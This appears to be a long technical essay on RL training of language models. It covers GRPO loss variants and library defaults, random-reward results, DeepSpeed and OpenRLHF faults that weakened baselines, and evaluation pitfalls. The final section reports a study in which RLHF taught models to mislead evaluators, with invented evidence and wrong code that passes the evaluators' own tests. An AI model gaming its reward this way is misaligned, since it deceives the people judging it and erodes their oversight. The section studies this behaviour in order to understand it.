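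Wang and colleagues also raise an objection about guessing. A model that guesses sixteen times on a four-option question will be right four times on average. If only one of the sixteen answers is right, that answer's advantage is 3.87, even though it may well have been a lucky guess.

Leaving out the division also has a drawback, because the size of the update then depends on the scale of the reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1, changing the reward for wrong answers from 0 to −1 doubles the undivided advantages but doesn't change the divided ones.

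With a learned reward model, as in RLHF, dividing by the standard deviation can produce a full-sized update from a score difference that may be only noise in the reward model. Suppose seven answers score 2.00 and one scores 2.01. The advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38, the same as if one answer had been right and seven wrong.

GRPO divides the reward by $s$ but not the KL penalty. As with PPO, dividing only the reward changes the effective $\beta$, but in GRPO the divisor differs from prompt to prompt, so a single reported $\beta$ doesn't show how strong the penalty is on each prompt. In the nearly tied group $s$ is 0.0033, against 0.33 in the group with one right answer, which makes the penalty effectively a hundred times weaker in the nearly tied group.

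### Long wrong answers

The division by length changes how the penalty spreads over an answer. Suppose one right answer and six wrong ones have 200 tokens each, and a seventh wrong answer has 2,000. All the wrong answers have an advantage of −0.38. The table shows the resulting weight on each of their tokens, in units of 0.00001, with the division by $s$ left in place:

| Divide by | Token in a short wrong answer | Token in the long wrong answer |
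|---|---|---|
| The answer's own length (original GRPO) | −23.6 | −2.4 |
| All tokens in the group | −11.1 | −11.1 |
| A constant, here 2,000 per answer (Dr. GRPO) | −2.4 | −2.4 |

In the first row, each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty. A model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer longer. Among right answers, short ones get more credit per token. Differences in overall scale between the rows matter less because Adam rescales gradients.

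The second row comes from DAPO, another GRPO variant. It treats the tokens within a group equally, but each token's weight still depends on the group's total length. If the long answer grew to 4,000 tokens, the weight on every wrong token in the group would fall from 11.1 to 7.0, and the weight on the right answer's tokens would fall by the same proportion. Dividing by a constant avoids this and also matches the ordinary gradient of expected reward, which adds up the tokens' contributions.

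The correction may matter little in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5B-parameter Qwen model on math and tested it on eight math benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 33.02%, GRPO 34.24% and Dr. GRPO 34.23%. Training added only about 1.2 points with either method, so a difference between them would be hard to see. The two methods differed more on individual benchmarks. Dr. GRPO scored 3.1 points higher on SAT math and 3.6 points lower on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. DAPO, which also changes the clipping and the choice of prompts, averaged 36.27%.

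### What "trained with GRPO" leaves open

Papers on GRPO print different versions of its objective. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sums the token terms without dividing by length, while Wang and colleagues divide by length.

The software varies more. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents eight losses that users of TRL, the company's training library, can choose through the `loss_type` setting. These include `grpo` and `dr_grpo`, but the default is `dapo`, so a user who keeps the GRPO trainer's defaults doesn't optimize the original GRPO objective. The defaults also divide rewards by the group's standard deviation and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to zero.

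Because these settings are separate, a user who chooses `dr_grpo` gets only half of Dr. GRPO. The loss divides by a constant, but the division by the standard deviation stays on unless the user also turns off `scale_rewards`. A methods section that reports "the Dr. GRPO loss in TRL" could mean the version with or without that division.

Another TRL loss, `bnpo`, averages over the tokens in each device's share of the batch, so its value depends on how a team splits the batch across devices. With one answer per device, it becomes the original GRPO loss. Two teams with the same total batch size and otherwise identical configurations could therefore train on different objectives because one used more GPUs.

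Defaults also change over time. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traces the histories of seven open training libraries up to October 2026. TRL made averaging over all tokens its default in August 2025. A script that relies on the default has optimized a different objective since then, so readers need the library version to tell which objective a run used.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, from the documentation of an earlier verl release, lists averaging over all tokens as the default and notes that the original paper averaged within each answer first. That release computes advantages with PPO's method by default, so users have to switch GRPO on. AReaL, a library for large-scale training, departs further from the original. The configuration table in its *GRPO Series* lists GRPO with advantages normalized over the whole batch, and its default GRPO setup omits the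 division by length.

Normalizing over the batch can change which answers the model learns from. For example, a batch might contain two questions, where all eight answers to the first are right and all eight to the second are wrong. Normalizing within each group gives every answer an advantage of zero, because the rewards in each group are equal. Normalizing over the batch gives the right answers +1 and the wrong ones −1, unless an earlier step has already centered the rewards by group.

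Even when two libraries offer the same choice, they name it differently. Pan's catalog includes these options:

| Library | Options for Dr. GRPO | Option for a separate upper clipping limit |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | `dr_grpo`, `scale_rewards` | `epsilon_high` |
| verl | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | `clip_ratio_high` |
| OpenRLHF | `dr_grpo`, `no_std_norm` | `eps_clip_low_high` |
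| slime | `disable_grpo_std_normalization` | `eps_clip_high` |

For preference training, the TRL default that deserves the most attention is $\beta = 0$, which turns off the KL penalty. Hugging Face justifies it by citing studies of reasoning in which the penalty was not essential. A program that checks math answers is hard to exploit, so drifting far from the starting model does limited harm. A learned reward model is easier to exploit, and anyone who trains on human preferences with this trainer's defaults has no KL penalty to guard against that.

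RLHF often combines several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. By default, TRL adds the rewards and then normalizes the sum. If helpfulness scores vary by 2 points within a group and harmlessness scores by 0.2, harmlessness has about a tenth of the influence. TRL can instead normalize each reward before adding them, which gives the two equal influence. If a paper reports only "equal weights", readers can't tell which method was used.

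Libraries also differ in how they handle grader crashes. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that the Verifiers library assigns a reward of zero after a crash, while TRL's GRPO code records a missing value. Assigning zero can make a right answer's advantage negative. If four of eight answers are right and the grader crashes on one of the right ones, only three count as right, and the fourth gets an advantage of −0.77 instead of +1.

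### What clipping does to rare and common tokens

Clipping acts on a ratio of probabilities, so it affects rare tokens differently from common ones. With a limit of 0.2, a token at probability 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which never applies because no probability can exceed 1. A token at 0.01 has a ceiling of 0.012, and once it reaches that, a good reward no longer pushes it up.

The lower limits also favor the common token. A bad reward stops lowering the common token's probability once it falls to 0.72, and the rare token's once it falls to 0.008. On a logarithmic scale, the rare token can fall slightly further before clipping (0.22) than it can rise (0.18). If good and bad rewards were assigned at random, clipping would cancel more of the updates that favor the rare token, and the model would drift toward what it already tended to write.

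The effect depends on clipping being active, and in TRL's default setup it isn't. The trainer makes only one update per batch, so $\varepsilon = 0.2$ has no effect, even though it appears in the configuration file. (TRL's logs also contain a figure called `clipped_ratio`, which is the share of answers that ran into the length limit. The share of clipped tokens appears under `clip_ratio`.)

The value of `epsilon_high` is hard to interpret without the rest of the configuration. Hugging Face cites recommended values of 0.28 with DAPO's method and 5.0 with CISPO, which clips a different quantity. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the same field to 0.0004 to reproduce GSPO. GSPO clips the average ratio over a whole answer, so even this small value lets the probability of a 1,000-token answer rise by about half.

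Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, see clipping mainly as a way to limit the size of updates. They find that it matters more to GRPO than reweighting by $\rho$, and that users can often set the clipping range much wider than usual and learn faster without losing stability. On this view, clipping keeps training stable and has little effect on what the model learns. The experiments with random rewards test this view.

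### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that GRPO could raise the math scores of some Qwen models even with rewards assigned by coin flip. The Qwen-Math family made large gains on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Several other model families showed no similar gains, and base Llama models got worse.

This is surprising because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. If the advantage $A$ is independent of the answer $y$, the average update is

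$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

Even with a zero average, a single run can drift, because each batch moves the model in a random direction and these moves add up to a random walk. One run that ends higher than it started is therefore weak evidence about whether the algorithm has a bias.

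Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping. They argued that it moves Qwen-Math models toward their most likely answers, which tend to be right because the models already have a good deal of mathematical knowledge. Underreported starting scores also inflated some of the gains in this literature, as the next section discusses.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested for a built-in bias on a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options, in this case equally good on average. GRPO drifted toward the option that was more likely to be chosen at the start, but REINFORCE, which neither normalizes nor clips, did not.

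If the same coin flip determines the reward for both options, the calculation above shows that dividing by the standard deviation can't cause this on the first update. Clipping on later updates is then the most plausible cause. So the bandit shows that the kind of bias Shao and colleagues proposed can exist, but not that it is large enough to matter in a language model.

Oertell and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with random rewards. Two algorithms that follow the true gradient more closely, RLOO and REBEL, left the scores flat. PPO and GRPO changed them considerably, but GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another. A steady bias toward the model's likeliest answers should push the same model in the same direction each time, so the opposite results look more like a random walk with large steps.

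### The case against clipping

Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by training the same 7B Qwen-Math model on random rewards with clipping on and off. They used 16 answers per prompt, a clipping limit of 0.2 and no KL penalty, and repeated each version several times. The runs without clipping often improved on MATH500, which should not have happened if clipping caused the gains. Runs with clipping could also get worse.

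Clipping was also rare, affecting about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. It did make the model more predictable, since the entropy of its answers (a measure of their variety) fell with clipping and rose without it. That fits the drift toward likely answers that Shao and colleagues described, but scores could rise whether entropy fell or rose. In a separate run without clipping, on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. The gradients then exploded around step 150 and performance collapsed, so clipping can still be useful.

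Chen and colleagues also support this with a calculation, but it is much less convincing than the result with clipping switched off. They show that, at their settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But both figures are average absolute sizes, which ignore direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part points in a different direction each time and largely cancels out over many steps, while a bias in the correction would accumulate. The total effect of random pushes of size 17 grows with the square root of the number of steps, while that of steady pushes of size 1 grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the extreme case, where the correction always pushes in the same direction, it would therefore catch up after about 290 steps ($17^2$).

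Their own explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less. Suppose $n$ of $G$ answers are right. Correct rewards would give the right answers a total push of $n(1 - n/G)$, before division by the standard deviation. Coin-flip rewards remove all of that push on average, and this loss, $n(G-n)/G$, shrinks as $n$ approaches $G$.

However, those two expressions are equal, so coin flips destroy the whole signal on average, whatever the model's accuracy. A strong model loses less only because it had less signal to begin with. The variance of the loss also shrinks at high accuracy, which can explain why strong models have smoother training curves, but not why those curves go up.

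Contamination could also explain the improvement. Researchers had found signs that Qwen-Math models saw the MATH500 problems before the test, so training with random rewards might just bring back memorized answers. Chen and colleagues respond that the distilled Llama model also improved, while a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen-Math model did not. This shows that contamination isn't sufficient for improvement, but it may still be necessary, because the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH500.

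### The starting model

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on arithmetic problems they generated themselves, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions, or checkpoints. They compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with a slightly later one, taken 5 billion tokens into a stage with more task-focused data.

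In the most informative experiment, both checkpoints trained on exactly the same stored answers with exactly the same random rewards. Each combination had 16 runs of 500 updates:

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Best run (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | +0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | +4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | +2.9 |
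| Later | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from either set of answers. For each set, both checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so the difference came from something about the starting model, not from the quality of the answers or the luck of which ones earned a reward.

In the second row, which uses answers from the earlier checkpoint, a single run accounts for nearly all of the later checkpoint's average gain. The average of 4.5 points over 16 runs amounts to 72 points in total, of which the best run contributed 66.5. The other fifteen averaged about 0.4 points. The fourth row's average depends less on its best run, since the other fifteen still averaged about 11.7 points.

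A model's starting accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy it can reach with training. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues found that correct rewards began to work earlier in pretraining than random ones, which produced large gains only after the task-focused stage had begun. The checkpoints ranked in a similar order under a form of supervised fine-tuning that hid the numbers in the training examples. Because supervised fine-tuning has no clipping, this similarity is another reason to doubt that clipping is the main cause.

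In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised one checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction too, no evaluation went above 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the model can't have learned mathematics from the questions. The instruction seems to have prompted a way of answering that the model already had, and some runs happened to strengthen it. The instruction also asked for the final answer in a set format, so part of the gain could come from putting the answer in that format.

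*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a broader set of surprising results, including claims that one training example is enough and that rewards needn't be accurate. Many of these results held only on tasks the model could already solve given several attempts. Ordinary training with correct rewards also worked on harder tasks.

The starting model's existing abilities are now a better supported explanation for the gains than clipping. The gains persist without clipping, and they vary with the starting checkpoint even when the data and rewards are the same. Clipping probably favors likely answers a little, as in the bandit, and contamination may contribute to Qwen-Math's gains on MATH500.

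But the model's existing ability is more a condition for the gains than a mechanism, and it doesn't explain why undirected updates should help on average. Part of the reason may be that a model starting at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so a random walk has more room to rise than to fall. This can't fully explain the gains in models that start at 50% or more.

### A random-reward control for preference training

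These experiments measured correctness, and we don't yet know whether random rewards also raise scores for helpfulness or harmlessness. Even so, when a model improves after training with any reward, the improvement need not come from what the reward measures. For example, a base model that saw many polite, well-organized answers in pretraining might produce more of them after almost any further training on chat prompts.

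This affects the evidential weight of a gain. In the example from the first section, a single run that gained 3 points had a weight of 0.50/0.067, or about 7.5. If 30% of runs with random rewards gain that much, the same result has a weight of only 0.50/0.30, or about 1.7, as evidence that the model learned from the preferences.

Researchers can measure that second probability by training with random rewards under otherwise identical settings. A good way to do this for GRPO is to shuffle the reward model's scores among the answers to each prompt. The group's mean and standard deviation stay the same, so the advantages have the same sizes as in the real run, but they no longer depend on which answer is better. For DPO, researchers can instead swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. If the real run gains 10 points over SFT and the shuffled runs gain 7 on average,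 only about 3 points come from the preferences.

The KL penalty should make such gains smaller in RLHF than in the math experiments. When rewards are random, every answer is equally good on average, so the SFT model is the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty, and the penalty pulls the policy back toward it after any drift. Chen and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. The control would show how much protection a given $\beta$ provides.

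A model that beats the control has learned something from the reward, but not necessarily something good. A model rewarded only for length would also beat the control, so Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward remains a useful second comparison.

The control needs as many seeds as the method it checks, and preferably more. Of the sixteen runs in which the later OLMo-2 checkpoint learned from the earlier one's answers, one reached 80%. Someone who had done only three of these runs would have missed it about four times out of five and concluded that random rewards do nothing.

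## Baselines weakened by software faults and evaluation settings

Random rewards may seem to raise scores partly because researchers underestimated the starting model's score. A team can also train its baseline badly without noticing. The clearest examples of both problems come from math reasoning, where a program checks the answers. These examples don't directly concern alignment, but they involve software and testing methods that preference training also uses.

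### Five methods with weak baselines

Developers usually train a model to reason in two stages, first with SFT on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. Several teams proposed methods that combine the two stages and reported that these beat the usual procedure.

In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that many of these comparisons relied on faulty SFT baselines. They examined five methods:

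| Method | How the team obtained its SFT baseline | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Trained it with OpenRLHF | Two software faults |
| Prefix-RFT | Took it from LUFFY | The same two faults |
| ReLIFT | Trained it with LLaMA-Factory, exact settings unreleased | Probably the first fault |
| SRFT | Trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than the others' | Poor tuning |
| HPT | Gave no details | Unknown |

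The faults affected only the baselines because the teams trained them with general-purpose SFT software and used separate reinforcement learning code for the new mixed methods. If the teams had used the faulty code for both, the errors might have partly canceled out.

### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a library that OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and Hugging Face's TRL can all use to train large models. A large batch often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before updating the model once. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can divide the optimizer's data among the GPUs, and in its stage 2 it divides the gradients too. It can also offload the optimizer's data to the computer's main memory.

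With offloading on in stages 1 and 2, DeepSpeed stored the first micro-batch's gradient in main memory but didn't add the later ones to the stored total. The last gradient still reached the optimizer along with the first, but the program lost all those in between. For three or more micro-batches with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_k$, the optimizer should have received the first quantity below but received the second:

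$$\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_k}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{g_1 + g_k}{k}.$$

Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so the small size of this gradient does little harm by itself. The lost data matter more, because with four micro-batches the program spends the full compute on every example but uses only half of them to update the model. Even after three passes, each in a new random order, about one example in eight ($0.5^3$) would never influence the model.

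The fault came from an earlier repair, described in DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, which was meant to correct how the library added up gradients in this same configuration. Someone pointed out the fault in a comment on that repair, but it stayed in the library for at least a year. Limozin then wrote the correction, which the developers accepted. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* reports that the corrected version matches both a run without offloading and a run with PyTorch's own method. This is good evidence that the library now works as intended.

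The same library has had other faults of this kind. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* corrects a fault that lost every gradient except the last when a batch was split across several backward() calls in one step. Another report describes a fault in DeepSpeed versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10 that left part of the gradient out of the average across GPUs. The report's formula gives an error of about 22% of the gradient at each step with eight GPUs and four micro-batches. Two runs with the same total batch size could therefore differ because one used smaller micro-batches.

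### A mean of means

The second fault was in OpenRLHF's code for SFT, which averaged the loss over the tokens on each GPU and then averaged the results. Suppose one GPU has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all 100 tokens is

$$\frac{10 \times 3 + 90 \times 1}{100} = 1.2,$$

but the mean of the two means is 2. Each token on the first GPU counts nine times as much as each token on the second. The two calculations always agree only if every GPU has the same number of tokens, which is unlikely when the examples are reasoning texts of very different lengths. The repair adds up the losses and the token counts across all GPUs before dividing.

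Here a token's weight depended on which answers happened to share its GPU, which nobody would choose on purpose. By contrast, researchers can reasonably disagree about whether each token or each answer should count equally, as they do with GRPO.

### What the repairs changed

Limozin and colleagues reproduced the faulty SFT baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, repaired both faults and trained it again. They also trained SFT models in verl, which has neither fault, and continued some of them with reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over math benchmarks:

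| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT in OpenRLHF, both faults present | 48.3 |
| SFT in OpenRLHF, both faults repaired | 54.0 |
| Best published mixed method (SRFT) | 53.2 |
| SFT in verl, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 |
| SFT in verl, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0 |

The repairs added 5.7 points, most of them from fixing the optimizer. SFT alone then scored about as well as the best mixed method, and the ordinary two-stage procedure beat that method by 3.8 points. The 50-step version used about 45% less computation than LUFFY.

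SRFT's lead came largely from poor tuning of the baseline. When Limozin and colleagues changed only the baseline's hyperparameters, the lead fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. A reader could have questioned those settings without knowing about any software fault.

The evidence that the old baselines were too weak is strong, but the new ranking is less certain. Limozin and colleagues reproduced rival methods with only one seed, so another run could change the 3.8-point lead. On three tests outside math, SRFT still did better than the two-stage procedure (62.5 against 59.9). With Llama 3.1 8B, the two-stage procedure led by 22.2 points, but the best rival's score came from its own paper, which used a different chat template (the fixed text that surrounds a question). Mixed training might also help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, but none of the five papers tested this.

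### Seeds, hardware and thirty questions

A correctly trained baseline can still lose points during testing. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models while varying evaluation settings that papers often don't report.

Many of these papers use AIME'24, a competition with 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues changed only the seed that controls how a model samples its answers, scores varied by up to 15 points. (They call this a standard deviation, but the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points, so it is more likely a range.) They recommend averaging scores over at least ten seeds on such small tests. That gives a reliable score on these 30 questions, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that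 comes from testing so few. If the questions were a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 30% could still have a standard error of up to 8 points.

Other settings mattered too:

- Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. A related setting, top_p, moved it by up to 8.
- A low limit on answer length cut off long solutions and lowered scores.
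- Leaving out the chat template hurt models that had learned to expect one.
- One model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over seeds.

Noise could explain up to half of the 8-point range in the hardware result, but probably not all of it. If the standard deviation between seeds is 6 points, five averages of ten seeds each would typically span about 4 points by chance.

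Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models in one standard setup. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the new test, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME'24 and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these differences was significant. DeepScaleR, which used the same starting model, kept a clear gain and scored 37.0%.

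The result was different for models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500 after one form of reinforcement learning, a large gain, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. The retest shows that readers can't tell from the original reports which gains are real, but not that reinforcement learning fails in general.

### Starting models scored too low

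In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers about reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with official figures or with Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests. Most of the papers had scored the starting model much too low, and in several, the trained model's score was lower than the starting model's score from a better test. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the low starting scores came from unsuitable temperatures, short length limits, prompts without examples, and programs that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

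One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on random rewards by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). It reports a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 15 points below Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure. With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. Graphcore Research, an outside group, also notes in its summary of the paper that a better baseline doesn't account for the whole gain.

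But this subtraction combines scores from two different tests. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points too, which would leave the gain unchanged. When a reader raised this objection, Chandak and colleagues replied that they could not retest the trained models because, as far as they knew, nobody had released them. They agreed that the papers gave insufficient evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker claim than that the gains were false.

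Shao and colleagues' paper contains what is in effect a reply. They tested the starting model with five prompts, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues' study. The last column assumes that an answer the program couldn't read counted as wrong:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Readable answers (%) | Accuracy among readable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 63 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77 |
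| SimpleRL-Zoo's | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66 |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 82 |

The low starting score was therefore a genuine result for the default prompt, which Qwen's developers had supplied. Readability explains only part of the differences between prompts, since the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default but a higher score. The placeholder text scored highest, but Shao and colleagues say that other random text doesn't always help, so its 19.4-point advantage partly reflects a lucky choice of text.

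Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each prompt, and it reached similar final scores with the first three prompts in the table. They see this as evidence that their findings hold across prompts. It supports that claim for the final scores, but the starting scores vary by 14 points, so the gains must vary by about 14 points too. With correct rewards, the gain would be 29 points from the default prompt and about 15 from SimpleRL-Zoo's. This suggests that a better prompt doesn't raise the scores before and after training equally, which supports Chandak and colleagues' subtraction.

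*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledges that differences in prompts make baseline scores hard to compare between papers. A February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still reports the original gains, but Shao and colleagues now take a position close to their critics', writing that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements."

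### Reading the same answers twice

When researchers release both the starting and trained versions of a model, others can test them under the same rules. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) does this for several models trained on math. Many scoring programs look for the final answer inside a LaTeX box, a typesetting command for marking results. A model that writes "The correct answer is B" without a box can get no credit even if B is right.

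Lyu scored each model's saved answers first with programs copied from public code and then with a program that also accepted an answer stated in the text. For four pairs of 7B models, the average gain on multiple-choice questions outside math was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with the second program. So 82% of the apparent gain came from where the models wrote their answers. When Lyu had other language models read a sample of the answers instead, the share was 77%.

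The share of the gain that comes from format depends on the model and the test. It was almost zero for a 32B pair that other developers had trained differently. On free-form math problems, both the starting and the trained 7B models boxed nearly every answer that Lyu's program could read, so programs that checked only the box showed almost no false gain. Misplaced answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the disputed gains on MATH-500. They matter more for RLHF papers that report multiple-choice scores alongside chat scores, because any further training can teach a model to put its answer where the scoring program checks.

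### When many papers agree

If several papers find a gain over SFT but share a faulty baseline, their errors are correlated, and together they may provide little more evidence than one of them would. Prefix-RFT and LUFFY used the same baseline scores.

Suppose $n$ papers estimate a gain, each with the same error variance, and the errors of any two papers have correlation $\rho$. Their average is as precise as an average of

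$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent papers. With five papers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7 papers. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.1.

The effect on evidential weight can be even larger. In the example from the first section, a single run shows a gain of at least 3 points with probability 0.50 if the true gain is 3, and 0.067 if it is zero. Now add a 5% chance of a software fault that weakens the baseline so much that every new method appears to gain at least 3 points. The papers may each use separate software, with separate chances of a fault, or they may all share one program:

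| Papers, all reporting a gain | Evidential weight, separate software | Evidential weight, shared software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 21 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 99 | 3.4 |
| 5 | about 2,100 | 1.6 |

When papers share software, a second paper adds a little evidence, but further agreement makes readers less confident. Each study has an even chance of detecting a true 3-point gain, so without a fault, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. A fault guarantees all five successes, so it becomes a more likely explanation as successes accumulate. Larger studies would avoid this decline, but the weight of the evidence still couldn't exceed 20, because the papers would all report a gain at least 5% of the time even if no method worked.

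The most useful next experiment here is to retrain the baseline with independent software. If the gain remains, a shared fault becomes much less likely and the earlier papers regain most of their weight. Limozin and colleagues did this with verl. A sixth paper using the same faulty program would have added almost no evidence.

Many papers in this literature test Qwen models on the same few benchmarks, so an unsuitable default prompt can inflate many of their gains at once. Preference studies often share a judge, such as GPT-4, and any bias it has toward longer answers can affect all their results.

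### Whether the faults affected preference training

OpenRLHF, TRL and LLaMA-Factory all support both SFT and preference training. The DeepSpeed fault was in code that adds up gradients for any loss, so it could also have affected reward models, DPO or PPO. The OpenRLHF fault was narrower because it was in the SFT loss. The standard DPO loss averages over preference pairs instead of tokens, so a mean of means is correct for DPO as long as every GPU has the same number of pairs. But a DPO run can still start from an SFT model trained with either fault.

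The effect on an RLHF result is hard to predict. Preference training might make up for some of what a weak SFT model failed to learn, which would exaggerate the gain over SFT. If the optimizer also dropped gradients during preference training, the new method would also be weakened, and the paper might understate its gain. In a comparison between DPO and PPO, the direction of the error would depend on which one used offloading.

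Nobody appears to have published a recheck of a preference-training result with the repaired software. Limozin and colleagues warn that the faults could have affected research in other areas, but they tested only math reasoning. The first step in rechecking a study is to see whether its training setup met all four conditions for the optimizer fault: an affected DeepSpeed version, stage 1 or 2, offloading to main memory, and more than two micro-batches per update. A team that kept its configuration files can do this in a few minutes, but readers usually can't, because papers seldom report whether the optimizer was offloaded.

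## The finding that RLHF teaches models to mislead people

The cases so far mostly concern gains that may be smaller than they look, but unreported choices can also exaggerate bad news. One of the best-known warnings about RLHF comes from a study in which training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. The study used human evaluators, found large effects and offered a plausible explanation. Other researchers later found that in half of the study, the model was answering questions about stories it had mostly not seen.

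### The original experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that an answer can look correct without being correct. If a reward model shares people's weaknesses in judging answers, training can raise the reward by making answers look better without making them more accurate. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

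The researchers used two tasks whose answers they could check independently. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a 7B Llama 2 model read a story of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, a 7B DeepSeek model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average). Both models went through SFT and then PPO.

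For the reading task, Wen and colleagues ran PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about questions like those in the task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators' judgments did with one another (0.63).

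The main results come from judgments by real people. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could see the story. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after PPO.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
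|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so a change in accuracy can't have caused the increase. There were roughly 100 such questions per setting, so each increase is about three standard errors. The error rate also rose for most evaluators, including nine of the ten programmers, so the result isn't due to a few people who were easily misled.

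Wen and colleagues also found that, after PPO, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the program written before PPO passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test, while the program written after PPO passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's.

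As a control, they trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This is good evidence that PPO itself was working and that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

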